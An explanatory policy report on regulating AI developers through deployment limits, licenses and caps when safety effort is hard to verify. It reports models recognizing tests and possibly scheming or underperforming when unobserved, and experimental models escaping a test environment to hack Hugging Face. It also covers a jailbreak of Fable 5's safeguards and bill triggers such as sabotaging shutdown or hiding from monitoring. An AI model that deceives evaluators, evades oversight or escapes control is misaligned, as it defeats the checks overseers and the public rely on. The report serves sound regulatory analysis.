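# Regulating AI Developers Through Deployment Limits When Safety Effort Is Hard to Verify

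## What is a deployment limit, and why is safety effort hard to verify?

A deployment limit is a rule that restricts whether, how widely or how fast a developer may put an AI system into use. The developer is the company that trains the system, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Deployment includes opening a chatbot to the public and selling access to other firms. It also includes internal deployment, where the developer uses the model inside the company, before any public release or without one.

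Deployment limits take three forms. A license is permission to develop or deploy that a regulator can refuse, condition or revoke. A cap is a numerical ceiling on a countable quantity, such as releases per year, users, requests or computing power. A ceiling per unit of time is called a throughput cap, and one that limits how much a technology may expand in each period, and that the regulator resets as use and evidence develop, is called an adaptive speed limit. A staged release lets a system out in steps, the way a new vaccine goes to a few dozen volunteers, then to some thousands, and only then to the public. These forms can be combined, for example by making a cap one of the conditions of a license.

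Regulators like deployment limits because they can check compliance. Counting releases is easy, and counting users is not much harder. The main purpose of a limit is to reduce disasters, and the number of disasters depends partly on how carefully the developer worked before each release, which is much harder to verify. A regulator that adopts a deployment limit therefore needs to know whether developers will respond with more safety work or less.

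### Inputs, effort and outcomes

Safety effort means the resources and care a developer devotes to making its systems less likely to cause harm. A regulator could look at inputs, such as staff, computing power and hours; at effort, meaning how well the developer used those inputs; or at outcomes, meaning the harms that do or don't occur.

Two companies could each have fifty safety researchers and the same computing budget, yet put different amounts of effort into safety. At one, the researchers spend the year looking for ways the model might fail, and they delay a launch when they find one. At the other, they just run the standard tests and record the passes. If the harm in question is rare, the two companies' outcomes may well be identical for years.

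Safety effort comes in two kinds. Per-deployment care is work that a developer must repeat for each release or customer, such as testing a new version or checking how a hospital plans to use it. Shared safety investment is work that a developer does once to protect every deployment, such as developing a better training method. A cap changes how many deployments a shared investment protects, so it may affect the two kinds of effort differently.

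Economists also distinguish between what is observable and what is verifiable. Behavior is observable if people close to it can see it, and verifiable if someone can prove it to a court or regulator well enough for a rule to depend on it. The cooks in a restaurant kitchen all know which of them skips washing his hands, but the health inspector, who comes twice a year, cannot fine him based on what they know. His habit is observable but unverifiable. Similarly, engineers at an AI company may know that their colleagues rushed the last round of tests, but "do not rush" is still a poor legal standard because rushing is hard to prove to a regulator.

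The difficulty of verifying safety effort matters because of moral hazard, the incentive to take too little care when the care is hidden and others bear part of the harm. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an extra safety check costs $10 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. The check saves $100 million in expected harm, so it is worth running. But if the developer would bear only 5% of the damage, the check saves it only $5 million, so it skips the check. It would run the check unprompted only if it bore at least 10% of the harm. The $5 million is the developer's private return to safety, which is what it gains from its own safety effort through reputation, avoided liability or fewer failures. This private return is rarely zero, but it is smaller than the total return.

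If the regulator could verify effort, it would order the check and wouldn't need a deployment limit. The case for deployment limits therefore depends largely on whether AI safety effort is hard to verify.

### Models that recognize tests

The natural way to check safety work is to test the product. A crash test tells an inspector a lot about how carefully a carmaker designed a car, because the car behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. AI models can often detect that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result.

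*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers asked each model to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The score was the probability that a model rates a randomly drawn test transcript as more test-like than a randomly drawn real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families did best in its family. Because the researchers asked the models directly, the result shows what they can do when prompted. It does not show how often models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

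Training can make a model more aware that it is being tested. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that this evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% in how often Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested over the course of its training. They also cite work in which OpenAI's o3 began to reason about being tested during training aimed only at capabilities. A developer can apparently produce a test-aware model without trying to.

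The rise to 20.6% comes from one experimental run, so it doesn't estimate the rate in released models. Nor does it show that a model that notices a test behaves worse once the test is over. The figure could also be too low, because researchers often count awareness by reading the reasoning a model writes out, and a model may recognize a test without writing so. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic looked at models' internal activity instead, it found signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

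The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues point to experiments by OpenAI and Apollo on scheming, which means secretly working against the developer's intentions while appearing to comply. Covert behavior increased when the experimenters suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation and decreased when they introduced reasoning about being tested. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models whose output stated that they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. The size of the effect probably varies by model and by test, so a regulator would have to know it in each case before trusting a passing grade.

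Running more tests does not fix this, as a small proof by Vishwarupe and colleagues shows. Suppose good behavior is scored from 0 to 1. One model scores 1 in every test and 0 in all real use, while another scores 0.5 everywhere. Over an even mix of test-like and realistic conditions, both models average 0.5, however many tests are run. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to measure the two conditions separately and compare the results. The proof establishes that such a pair of models is possible, but nobody has shown that a developer has built anything so extreme. Even a much smaller gap between testing and real use can invalidate a safety claim. In the paper's hypothetical example, a test finds scheming in 5% of cases, and the permitted rate is 10%. If the test setting suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the true rate in use is 25%.

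Apollo, an outside evaluator, ran into this problem when it tested Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card for the model (the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks), Apollo received two early versions in January 2026. Its preliminary tests found no egregious misbehavior, but the model reasoned a great deal about being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop. It gave no formal assessment, and according to the summary it co-wrote, the testing should not be treated as evidence for or against the model.

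### Why a clean record is weak evidence

Perhaps the regulator could ignore tests and look at outcomes. A developer whose models have never caused a catastrophe must be doing something right.

Statisticians have a shortcut for how much a spotless record is worth, called the rule of three. Suppose each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Now find the value of *p* at which so clean a run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

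(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper 95% confidence bound is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A thousand clean trials rule out only failure rates above roughly 0.3%. Ruling out rates above one in ten thousand takes 30,000 clean trials.

For a developer that has released 20 models without a catastrophe, the bound is 3/20, or 15% per release (the exact calculation gives 14%). The record alone cannot rule out a risk that high, although hardly anyone would guess it was.

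A developer's track record is also a poor way to tell whether it is careful or careless. Suppose a careful company would cause one catastrophe per thousand releases and a careless one would cause one per hundred. After 20 releases, the careful company has a 98% chance of a clean record and the careless company has an 82% chance. A regulator who started at even odds that a company was careful, and then saw 20 clean releases, should move only to about 55 to 45 in favor of careful, which is a very weak basis for granting a license.

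A popular model has an enormous number of conversations, so its record in use shows precisely how often it fails in ordinary ways, such as giving wrong dosages or insulting customers. The record is a weaker guide to catastrophes because the conversations are not independent trials. They all involve the same model with the same weaknesses, and a disaster may be set off by one skilled attacker or one unusual situation that has not come up yet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, attached a similar warning to its own work on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic printed it. The institute wrote that the model might sabotage research only extremely rarely, or might wait for a setting where it was highly confident of escaping notice. The record also starts over with each new model.

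A risk ceiling, which is a maximum permitted probability of catastrophe per period, has to rest on assessors' judgment because no track record is long enough to estimate the actual probability.

### Developers write most of the evidence

Most of the evidence assessors have comes from the companies. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that frontier developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public reads. Outside evaluators typically work at a developer's invitation or for hire, often on a very short timetable. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that many rigorous audits need more than "black-box" access, in which the auditor can only send a model questions and read its answers. According to *Embedded Assessments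 for Frontier AI* (2026), most third-party evaluations have also not covered the developer's live internal systems. That has begun to change, as the evaluation group METR ran a pilot in March 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to host embedded evaluators.

What have the companies promised in writing? After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve of them published safety frameworks, documents that set out how a company will identify and manage catastrophic risks from its models. In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI, an organization that rates AI companies' risk management, graded all twelve. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, used 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, each scored from 0% to 100%. Overall grades ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The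 items on outside verification did worse than that, with one exception:

| What the framework commits the company to | Highest scores among the twelve |
|---|---|
| Outside verification that security measures are sufficient | Anthropic 25%, OpenAI 25% |
| Outside verification of safeguards against misuse | OpenAI 25%, G42 25% |
| Outside vetting of the company's test protocols | No company above 25% |
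| Outside replication of its capability tests | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25% |
| External audit or review | G42 90%, Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50% |
| Letting outside evaluators report without interference | All twelve 0% |

The exception is external audit, and it is less reassuring than it looks. Anthropic earned its 75% for roughly annual reviews that, by its own wording, cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor on those terms can confirm that staff carried out the steps in the policy. Whether they carried them out well, or whether the steps do any good, falls outside the review. G42, an Emirati company, promised annual audits of compliance with its framework. (SaferAI helped write that framework, as the researchers disclose.)

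These grades assess documents, so a company with excellent private practices but a terse framework would score badly, while one that didn't follow its own detailed framework would score well. xAI did fail to follow through on a commitment to share its test results when it released Grok 4 without a model card. The criteria are also deliberately demanding for such a young industry, and at least one grade is out of date, since Anthropic replaced the assessed policy in February 2026. The low scores therefore do not establish that the companies are careless. They do support a narrower claim, made by Stelling and colleagues, that describes a regulator's main difficulty: without independent auditing, an outsider cannot tell whether a company's paperwork reflects its actual safety practices.

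### Spending on safety may buy little of it

Because inputs are easier to count than effort, a regulator might instead require a company to commit a minimum share of its resources, such as a fifth of its computing power, to safety research. This has some appeal, since a company that commits nothing to safety will not achieve much of it.

The weakness of a safety budget is that the company decides what counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully, for example, makes it safer in some respects and also makes it sell better. A firm that must show a larger safety budget can move such work into it without changing what anyone does. Even sincere spending goes toward what people can measure. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI drives down the cost of producing work while the cost of checking it stays tied to human time, so more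 and more output meets the measurable targets but misses what people wanted. They are writing about work by AI agents across the economy, not safety budgets, but safety research seems exposed to the same problem, because it is easier to produce more tests and reports than to get more expert attention to whether they mean anything.

In OpenAI and Apollo's work on scheming, training reduced the covert behavior that testers saw, but it also made the models more aware of their situation. Vishwarupe and colleagues raise the possibility that part of the improvement came from that awareness, in which case some of the money went toward training models to behave well when they recognize a test. Nobody has shown how large that part is. The researchers were capable, tried hard and reported the complication openly, yet it is still unclear how much safer the training made the models. A rule requiring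 developers to spend a set share of their budget on safety would count all of this spending.

### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders can still verify some things, such as when a company released a model and whether it published the documents it promised. With a legal right to see records, they can also count users, requests, staff and computing power, and confirm that a particular test ran on a particular version of a model. Auditors can check whether an AI company followed its own procedures, as they do in many other industries.

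Outsiders can also prove that a model is able to do something dangerous. If a tester gets it to break into a well-defended network, it has that ability, whether or not it recognized the test. Evaluation awareness mainly weakens claims that a model *would not* do something. It also weakens claims that a model *cannot*, though less so, because a model may deliberately underperform. However, Vishwarupe and colleagues note that if test conditions bring out more of the bad behavior than real use does, the test result is a valid upper limit on the rate in use. Evaluators can also use *EvalDetectBench* to measure how recognizable a test is, and give less weight to results from tests that are easy to recognize.

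Much of this evidence is more useful for proving carelessness than care. An outsider can often prove a lapse, such as a missing report, a skipped test or a model that fails publicly, but a careful company and a lucky one can leave the same records. A regulator can therefore punish some kinds of carelessness with confidence, but would struggle to write a rule that rewards thoroughness.

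## What deployment limits do AI developers face in late 2026?

As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union caps how many models a developer may release in a year or how many people may use a model. Officials can intervene over a particular model, usually after something has gone wrong or someone has warned that it might. Companies have also set their own limits, which they can remove.

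The trigger for a limit matters as much as its size. Developers have a reason to fix weak safeguards if officials impose a limit when someone breaks them, but a limit based on how much computing power a company uses treats careful and careless developers the same.

### Europe can withdraw a model, American states cannot

The European Commission has the broadest standing power to limit deployment. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, like GPT or Claude. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

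The Commission can remove a model from the market, but a developer does not need its approval before launch. The Commission can evaluate the model itself if the company's documents leave questions open or if it is investigating a Europe-wide risk. It doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless, which avoids much of the problem of verifying safety effort. But it still needs good evidence about the model, which is harder to get when models recognize tests.

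California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model (one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations) and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law gives officials no power to stop a release, but a release is illegal if the developer's framework rules it out. Developers write their own frameworks and can change them if they publish the new version and their reasons.

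The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act replaces that ban with disclosure duties close to California's and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois' SB 315 requires outside audits as well as disclosure. An audit may embarrass a company into delaying a launch, but it does not give the state the power to block one.

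### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government is known to have forced a leading model off the market only once, and it used a law written for other purposes.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

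The evidence was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and by that evening officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

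Anthropic then tested other models and reported that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, and the government did not publish a case against it. But Anthropic named the models it tested, so anyone with the Amazon report could check the comparison.

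The order's legal basis was shaky. Commerce issued it as an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a license to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two problems. First, Commerce cited a regulation about military-intelligence users from specific countries, such as Russia and China, but applied the order to foreign nationals from everywhere. Second, using a chatbot may not count as exporting it. Export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, and someone who sends Fable a question never sees its code or its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

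The government's best reply is probably that a rival can distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers, so enough access might amount to a slow release of the technology. But the same regulations exclude compiled software from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct source code from it. One company sued on June 23, and the government withdrew the order a week later.

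The government lifted the order in two steps, letting selected US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and ending the license requirement for both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing it. Anthropic restored Fable the next day. By then it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity.

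The suspension led to a new classifier that closed one hole in the safeguards. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding, which is a real drawback if the hole was as minor as Anthropic maintained. Anthropic said that government researchers who tested both the old and the new safeguards found them extraordinarily strong, which suggests that the old ones were already good. The promises about future releases may do more for safety than the new classifier.

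The episode also showed developers that safety effort may not prevent such an order. In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on these safeguards, and it and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking them. Anthropic was able to offer the model again after it fixed a specific, demonstrable flaw and agreed to cooperate. Officials could check that fix far more easily than they could judge the months of work before it. Anthropic argued that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow bypass, new releases would essentially halt across the industry, because no developer can prevent all such bypasses. That seems right as a description of the standard, although the government never said it would apply the standard to everyone.

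### An informal license

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. In June President Trump had also signed an executive order that, according to Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident*, allows the government to assess the national security risks of the most advanced models before their public release. OpenAI then held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave the model only to a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't mind extensive testing but disliked having the government pick his customers.

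CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes a post in which Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. Licensing agencies give approval, and by October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was describing the administration's framework for AI models as a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published the framework, and it was unclear which models it covered.

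A developer can hardly ignore a request from a government that recently took a competitor's model off the market. The arrangement may therefore restrict releases about as firmly as a statute would, but it probably does less for safety, because a company that doesn't know the standard can't tell which safety work would help it pass. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law.

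### A computing threshold for Chinese developers

In November 2026 the Commerce Department adopted a rule that includes a specific number, but it did so to protect national security, not to make developers more careful. Since 2022, US companies have generally needed a license to sell advanced chips to China. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could still remotely rent such chips in data centers in other countries.

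The new rule closes that gap with a threshold. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters need a license to supply covered chips to any data center that will give companies based in China and certain other countries more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, measures how much computing a chip can do, and 12 million units is roughly what 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. The threshold also applies across linked data centers, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting the chips between buildings.

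The rule took effect on November 19, but some operators already serving these customers have until February 17, 2027, to get permission. It limits inputs to training, so it is only indirectly a deployment limit, but it may slow releases considerably. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a person familiar with the operations of Moonshot, a Chinese developer, who said its major releases could go from about six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all overseas computing power. The article also reports a delay at another Chinese developer, Zhipu, whose GLM-5.5 model was due in November. One source said the restrictions could push that release into 2027. The rule had been in force for only a week when news of the delay came out, so the rule is unlikely to be the only cause.

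The threshold does not depend on how safe the models are. A Chinese lab with excellent safety practices would need the same computing power as a reckless one, and its supplier would need the same license.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

H.R. 9917, a bill in Congress, would give the US government explicit power to slow a model down. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its experimental models had left a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

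The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at market cloud prices. It would cover only companies that offer the technology to outside customers and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses would be exempt. Homeland Security would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, so these thresholds could change.

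Covered companies would have to be able to cut off users, stop a model from answering and shut it down. When writing the detailed rules, Homeland Security would have to consider a graduated scheme, with stronger responses to greater danger. The scheme could begin with throttling, which means reducing how fast the model answers requests, how many people can use it or how much computing power it gets.

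The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes this as a power to slow down or shut down a system that *can* cause catastrophic harm. The bill itself is narrower, since the Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" *has occurred*. There are four kinds:

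- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- unintended behavior by the system causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage;
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from monitoring;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

These triggers concern what the system did, so officials would not have to judge how careful the company had been. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. No answer within five days would count as a refusal, and the company could also go to a federal appeals court. Disobeying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. At that rate, a company just over the revenue threshold would owe a year's revenue from the technology in 25 days.

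All four kinds of incident exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This leaves a gap for cases like the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test. Homeland Security could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the models escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, but the company could argue that the whole episode was still a test. The bill also leaves some doubt about whether it covers an experimental model that the company hasn't yet offered to customers, so the emergency power might not apply to an internal deployment, even though such a deployment could cause the same harm.

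Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) criticizes the bill as a knee-jerk reaction to one incident. The timing doesn't quite support that, because the draft is stamped July 13, at least a week before OpenAI's disclosure. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a better objection in the same article. He predicts that companies will do only what the law requires, when they might otherwise have competed on safety. The bill mainly requires companies to be able to shut a model down, and a company could meet that requirement while doing very little to make a shutdown unnecessary.

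Republican Senator John Kennedy proposed a milder version, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would also require a kill switch but let the company decide whether to use it. On September 16, fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked an attempt to fast-track the bill (News, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Paul worried that such an open-ended mandate would cover search engines and medical software. The choice between the two bills matters a great deal for incentives, because a company deciding whether to shut down its own model also faces moral hazard.

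### Limits that companies set for themselves

Some of the tightest release restrictions of 2026 were voluntary. On September 1, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, its internal policy for rating its models' dangerous abilities. Axios, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. OpenAI released the rest of the model in stages, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Most users lose little because the restriction targets the dangerous capability.

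OpenAI also held back a whole model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It dropped the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Few outsiders could have produced that evidence. OpenAI apparently had enough to gain from safety to cancel the launch anyway, perhaps because the Hugging Face breach had made another incident so damaging. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some training that summer.

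Anthropic, by contrast, loosened its limits in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. The old version included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), reported that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over competitors. A reasonable argument for this change is that a company that pauses alone may just hand the lead to a less careful one. But the leading companies are often close together, so the condition may release Anthropic from pausing when a race makes a pause most useful.

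A company that sets a voluntary limit can use private information that no regulator has, but the limit lasts only as long as the company wants it to. The White House Accord of September 2026, in which six companies accepted outside auditors, is also voluntary.

### Request quotas as a throughput cap

AI companies already limit how much each customer can use a model in a given period, mainly because computing power is scarce. A regulator could turn this system of limits into a throughput cap.

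When Fable 5 came back in July, Anthropic let subscribers on most paid plans spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it, and charged separately for anything beyond that. It had planned to end this included access after a week, but from July 20 it kept Fable in its more expensive plans, still at 50% of the limits. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the original plan to worries about computing capacity and its reversal to competition, mostly from GPT-5.6, so Anthropic set and then reset this quota for commercial reasons.

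To enforce a quota, the provider links each request to an account, adds it to a running total and refuses further requests once the account has used up its allowance. In a common design, the allowance refills at a steady rate *r* up to a maximum *B*. Over a period *t* a customer can then use at most

*B* + *r* × *t*

If a rate limit allows up to 1,000 requests at once and refills at 100 per minute, a customer can send at most 7,000 requests in an hour. The provider can change either number without changing the model.

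These quotas do not yet cap a model's total use, because they apply to each account separately. A million accounts with 200 requests a day each could send 200 million requests, and if the number of accounts doubles, so does the ceiling. A regulator that wanted a throughput cap would have to limit the sum across all accounts:

*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ ≤ *Q*

Each *x* is one account's use in the period, and *Q* is the cap. The provider could divide *Q* among customers however it liked, for example by lowering everyone's allowance or by raising prices until demand fell.

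A quota on use would probably work in practice. Providers keep accurate counts of use because they bill by them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens (a token is a short chunk of text) and $40 per million output tokens, and an auditor could compare reported use with revenue. Regulators can also tighten a quota gradually, whereas the June order left Anthropic no workable choice but to turn Fable off. If Commerce had told Anthropic to halve the number of requests per account, the company could probably have complied and kept the model running. The Kill Switch Act also uses a graduated scheme, and the Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* describes the bill as a power to "rate-limit" models.

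The number of requests is a crude measure of danger, because a few hundred from a skilled attacker might do more harm than a million requests for recipes. A cap on requests would therefore do more to limit the spread of a typical failure than to prevent a single disastrous use. Customer quotas also don't cover internal deployment.

The limits compare as follows:

| Limit | Quantity restricted | Trigger | Evidence required | Legal force |
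|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | A model's availability in the EU | Breach of the provider's duties, or a systemic risk | The Commission's own assessment, which may include testing the model | Binding, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | None | New frontier model or serious incident | The company's published framework and reports | Binding, but cannot block a release |
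| New York RAISE Act | None | Similar to California's | The company's disclosures | Binding from January 2027, but cannot block a release |
| Illinois SB 315 | None | Applies to large developers | Disclosures and an outside audit | Binding, but cannot block a release |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Access by foreign nationals | Report of a safeguard bypass | None published | Binding June 12–30, 2026, on doubtful authority |
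| US pre-release review | Launch date and early customers | Planned release of an advanced model | Government testing, to an unpublished standard | Informal, but hard to refuse |
| US remote-computing rule | Computing power for companies based in China and certain other countries | More than 12 million aggregate TPP | Chip capacity and customers' ownership | Binding since November 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Answering speed, users, computing power or the whole model | A covered incident | Homeland Security's finding that it occurred | Bill |
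| AI Emergency Button Act | The whole model | The company's decision | Left to the company | Bill, fast-tracking blocked |
| GPT-6 Astra's cyber restrictions | Users of its full cyber abilities | "Critical" rating | OpenAI's assessment | Voluntary |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | Model exceeded its authorized scope | OpenAI's internal tests | Voluntary |
| Anthropic's conditional pause | Development | Inadequate safeguards while Anthropic has a significant lead | Anthropic's judgment | Voluntary |
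| Providers' request quotas | Use per account per period | Customer reaches the allowance | Usage records | Contract with the customer |

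## Does a cap on deployment lead a developer to do more safety work or less?

A cap on deployment could lead a developer to do more safety work or less. Launches and safety work often need the same engineers, so a company that launches less has more time for safety. But a company that can't deploy its models widely also gains less by making them safe. Which effect is stronger depends on the developer's costs and gains, which a regulator can't observe much better than it can observe safety effort.

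The argument that a limit might raise effort comes from research on pay. Many jobs consist of several tasks, and employers can measure some much better than others. An employer who pays for results on the measurable tasks may get less work on the others.

### Paying teachers for test scores

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether schools should pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder, while opponents thought they would neglect whatever the tests left out, such as creative thinking. In the paper's model, the opponents can be right even when the tests are perfectly accurate.

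The teacher chooses how much effort to put into basic skills, *t*₁, and higher-order thinking, *t*₂, at a personal cost *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂). The school measures basic skills with some error and can't measure higher-order thinking at all, so it pays a salary plus a commission α on the measured results. The teacher still does some work on higher-order thinking because, in the model, people like their work up to a point, and the teacher stops when more of it becomes unpleasant.

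Now the school raises the commission, and the teacher does one more unit of basic skills. This leaves less time and energy, so higher-order thinking starts to feel like a cost sooner. Write *C*₁₂ for the amount by which a unit of basic-skills work raises the marginal cost of higher-order thinking, and *C*₂₂ for the amount by which a unit of higher-order thinking raises its own marginal cost. To get back to the stopping point, the teacher cuts *t*₂ by *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂. If a unit of basic skills is worth *B*₁ to the school and a unit of higher-order thinking is worth *B*₂, the school's net gain is

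*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂

When the test is perfectly accurate, the best commission equals this net gain. A noisy test makes the teacher's pay risky, which lowers the best commission:

α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / [1 + *r*σ²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)]

Here *r* is how much the teacher dislikes risk, σ² is the variance of the measurement error, and *C*₁₁ is the rate at which the marginal cost of basic-skills work rises as the teacher does more of it.

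Suppose the test is accurate, a unit of basic skills is worth 10 to the school, and each unit of basic skills gained reduces higher-order thinking by half a unit. If a unit of higher-order thinking is also worth 10, the best commission is 5. If it is worth 20, the school should pay no commission. Above 20, the best commission is negative, so the school should discourage test preparation even though it values the basic skills the test measures.

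Holmstrom and Milgrom get a starker result for home remodeling. Homeowners rarely offer a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and unpleasant. If the contractor finds an hour of careful work exactly as tiring as an hour of fast work, any bonus for speed, however small, leads the contractor to spend every hour on speed and none on care. If a careless job is worthless to the owner, the best contract is a flat fee, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. With a flat fee, the contractor works a moderate number of hours and is willing to divide them as the owner asks.

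An AI developer is in much the same position as the teacher. Customers pay it for deployments, which works like a large commission on one task, and hardly anyone pays it directly for safety effort. A regulator can't cut those payments the way a school can cut a teacher's commission, but it can limit deployment.

### Restricting one task to help another

According to Holmstrom and Milgrom, an employer can get more work on a task either by rewarding it or by making the alternatives less attractive. The less accurately the employer can measure the task, the more it should rely on restricting the alternatives.

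The model describes employees who do personal business on company time. The employer can ban a personal activity outright but can't monitor how long someone spends on it. If the employer allows the activity, the employee continues until another hour of it is worth no more than an hour's commission at work. If the employer bans it, all the hours freed up go to the employer's work, because total hours worked in the model don't depend on which activities are allowed.

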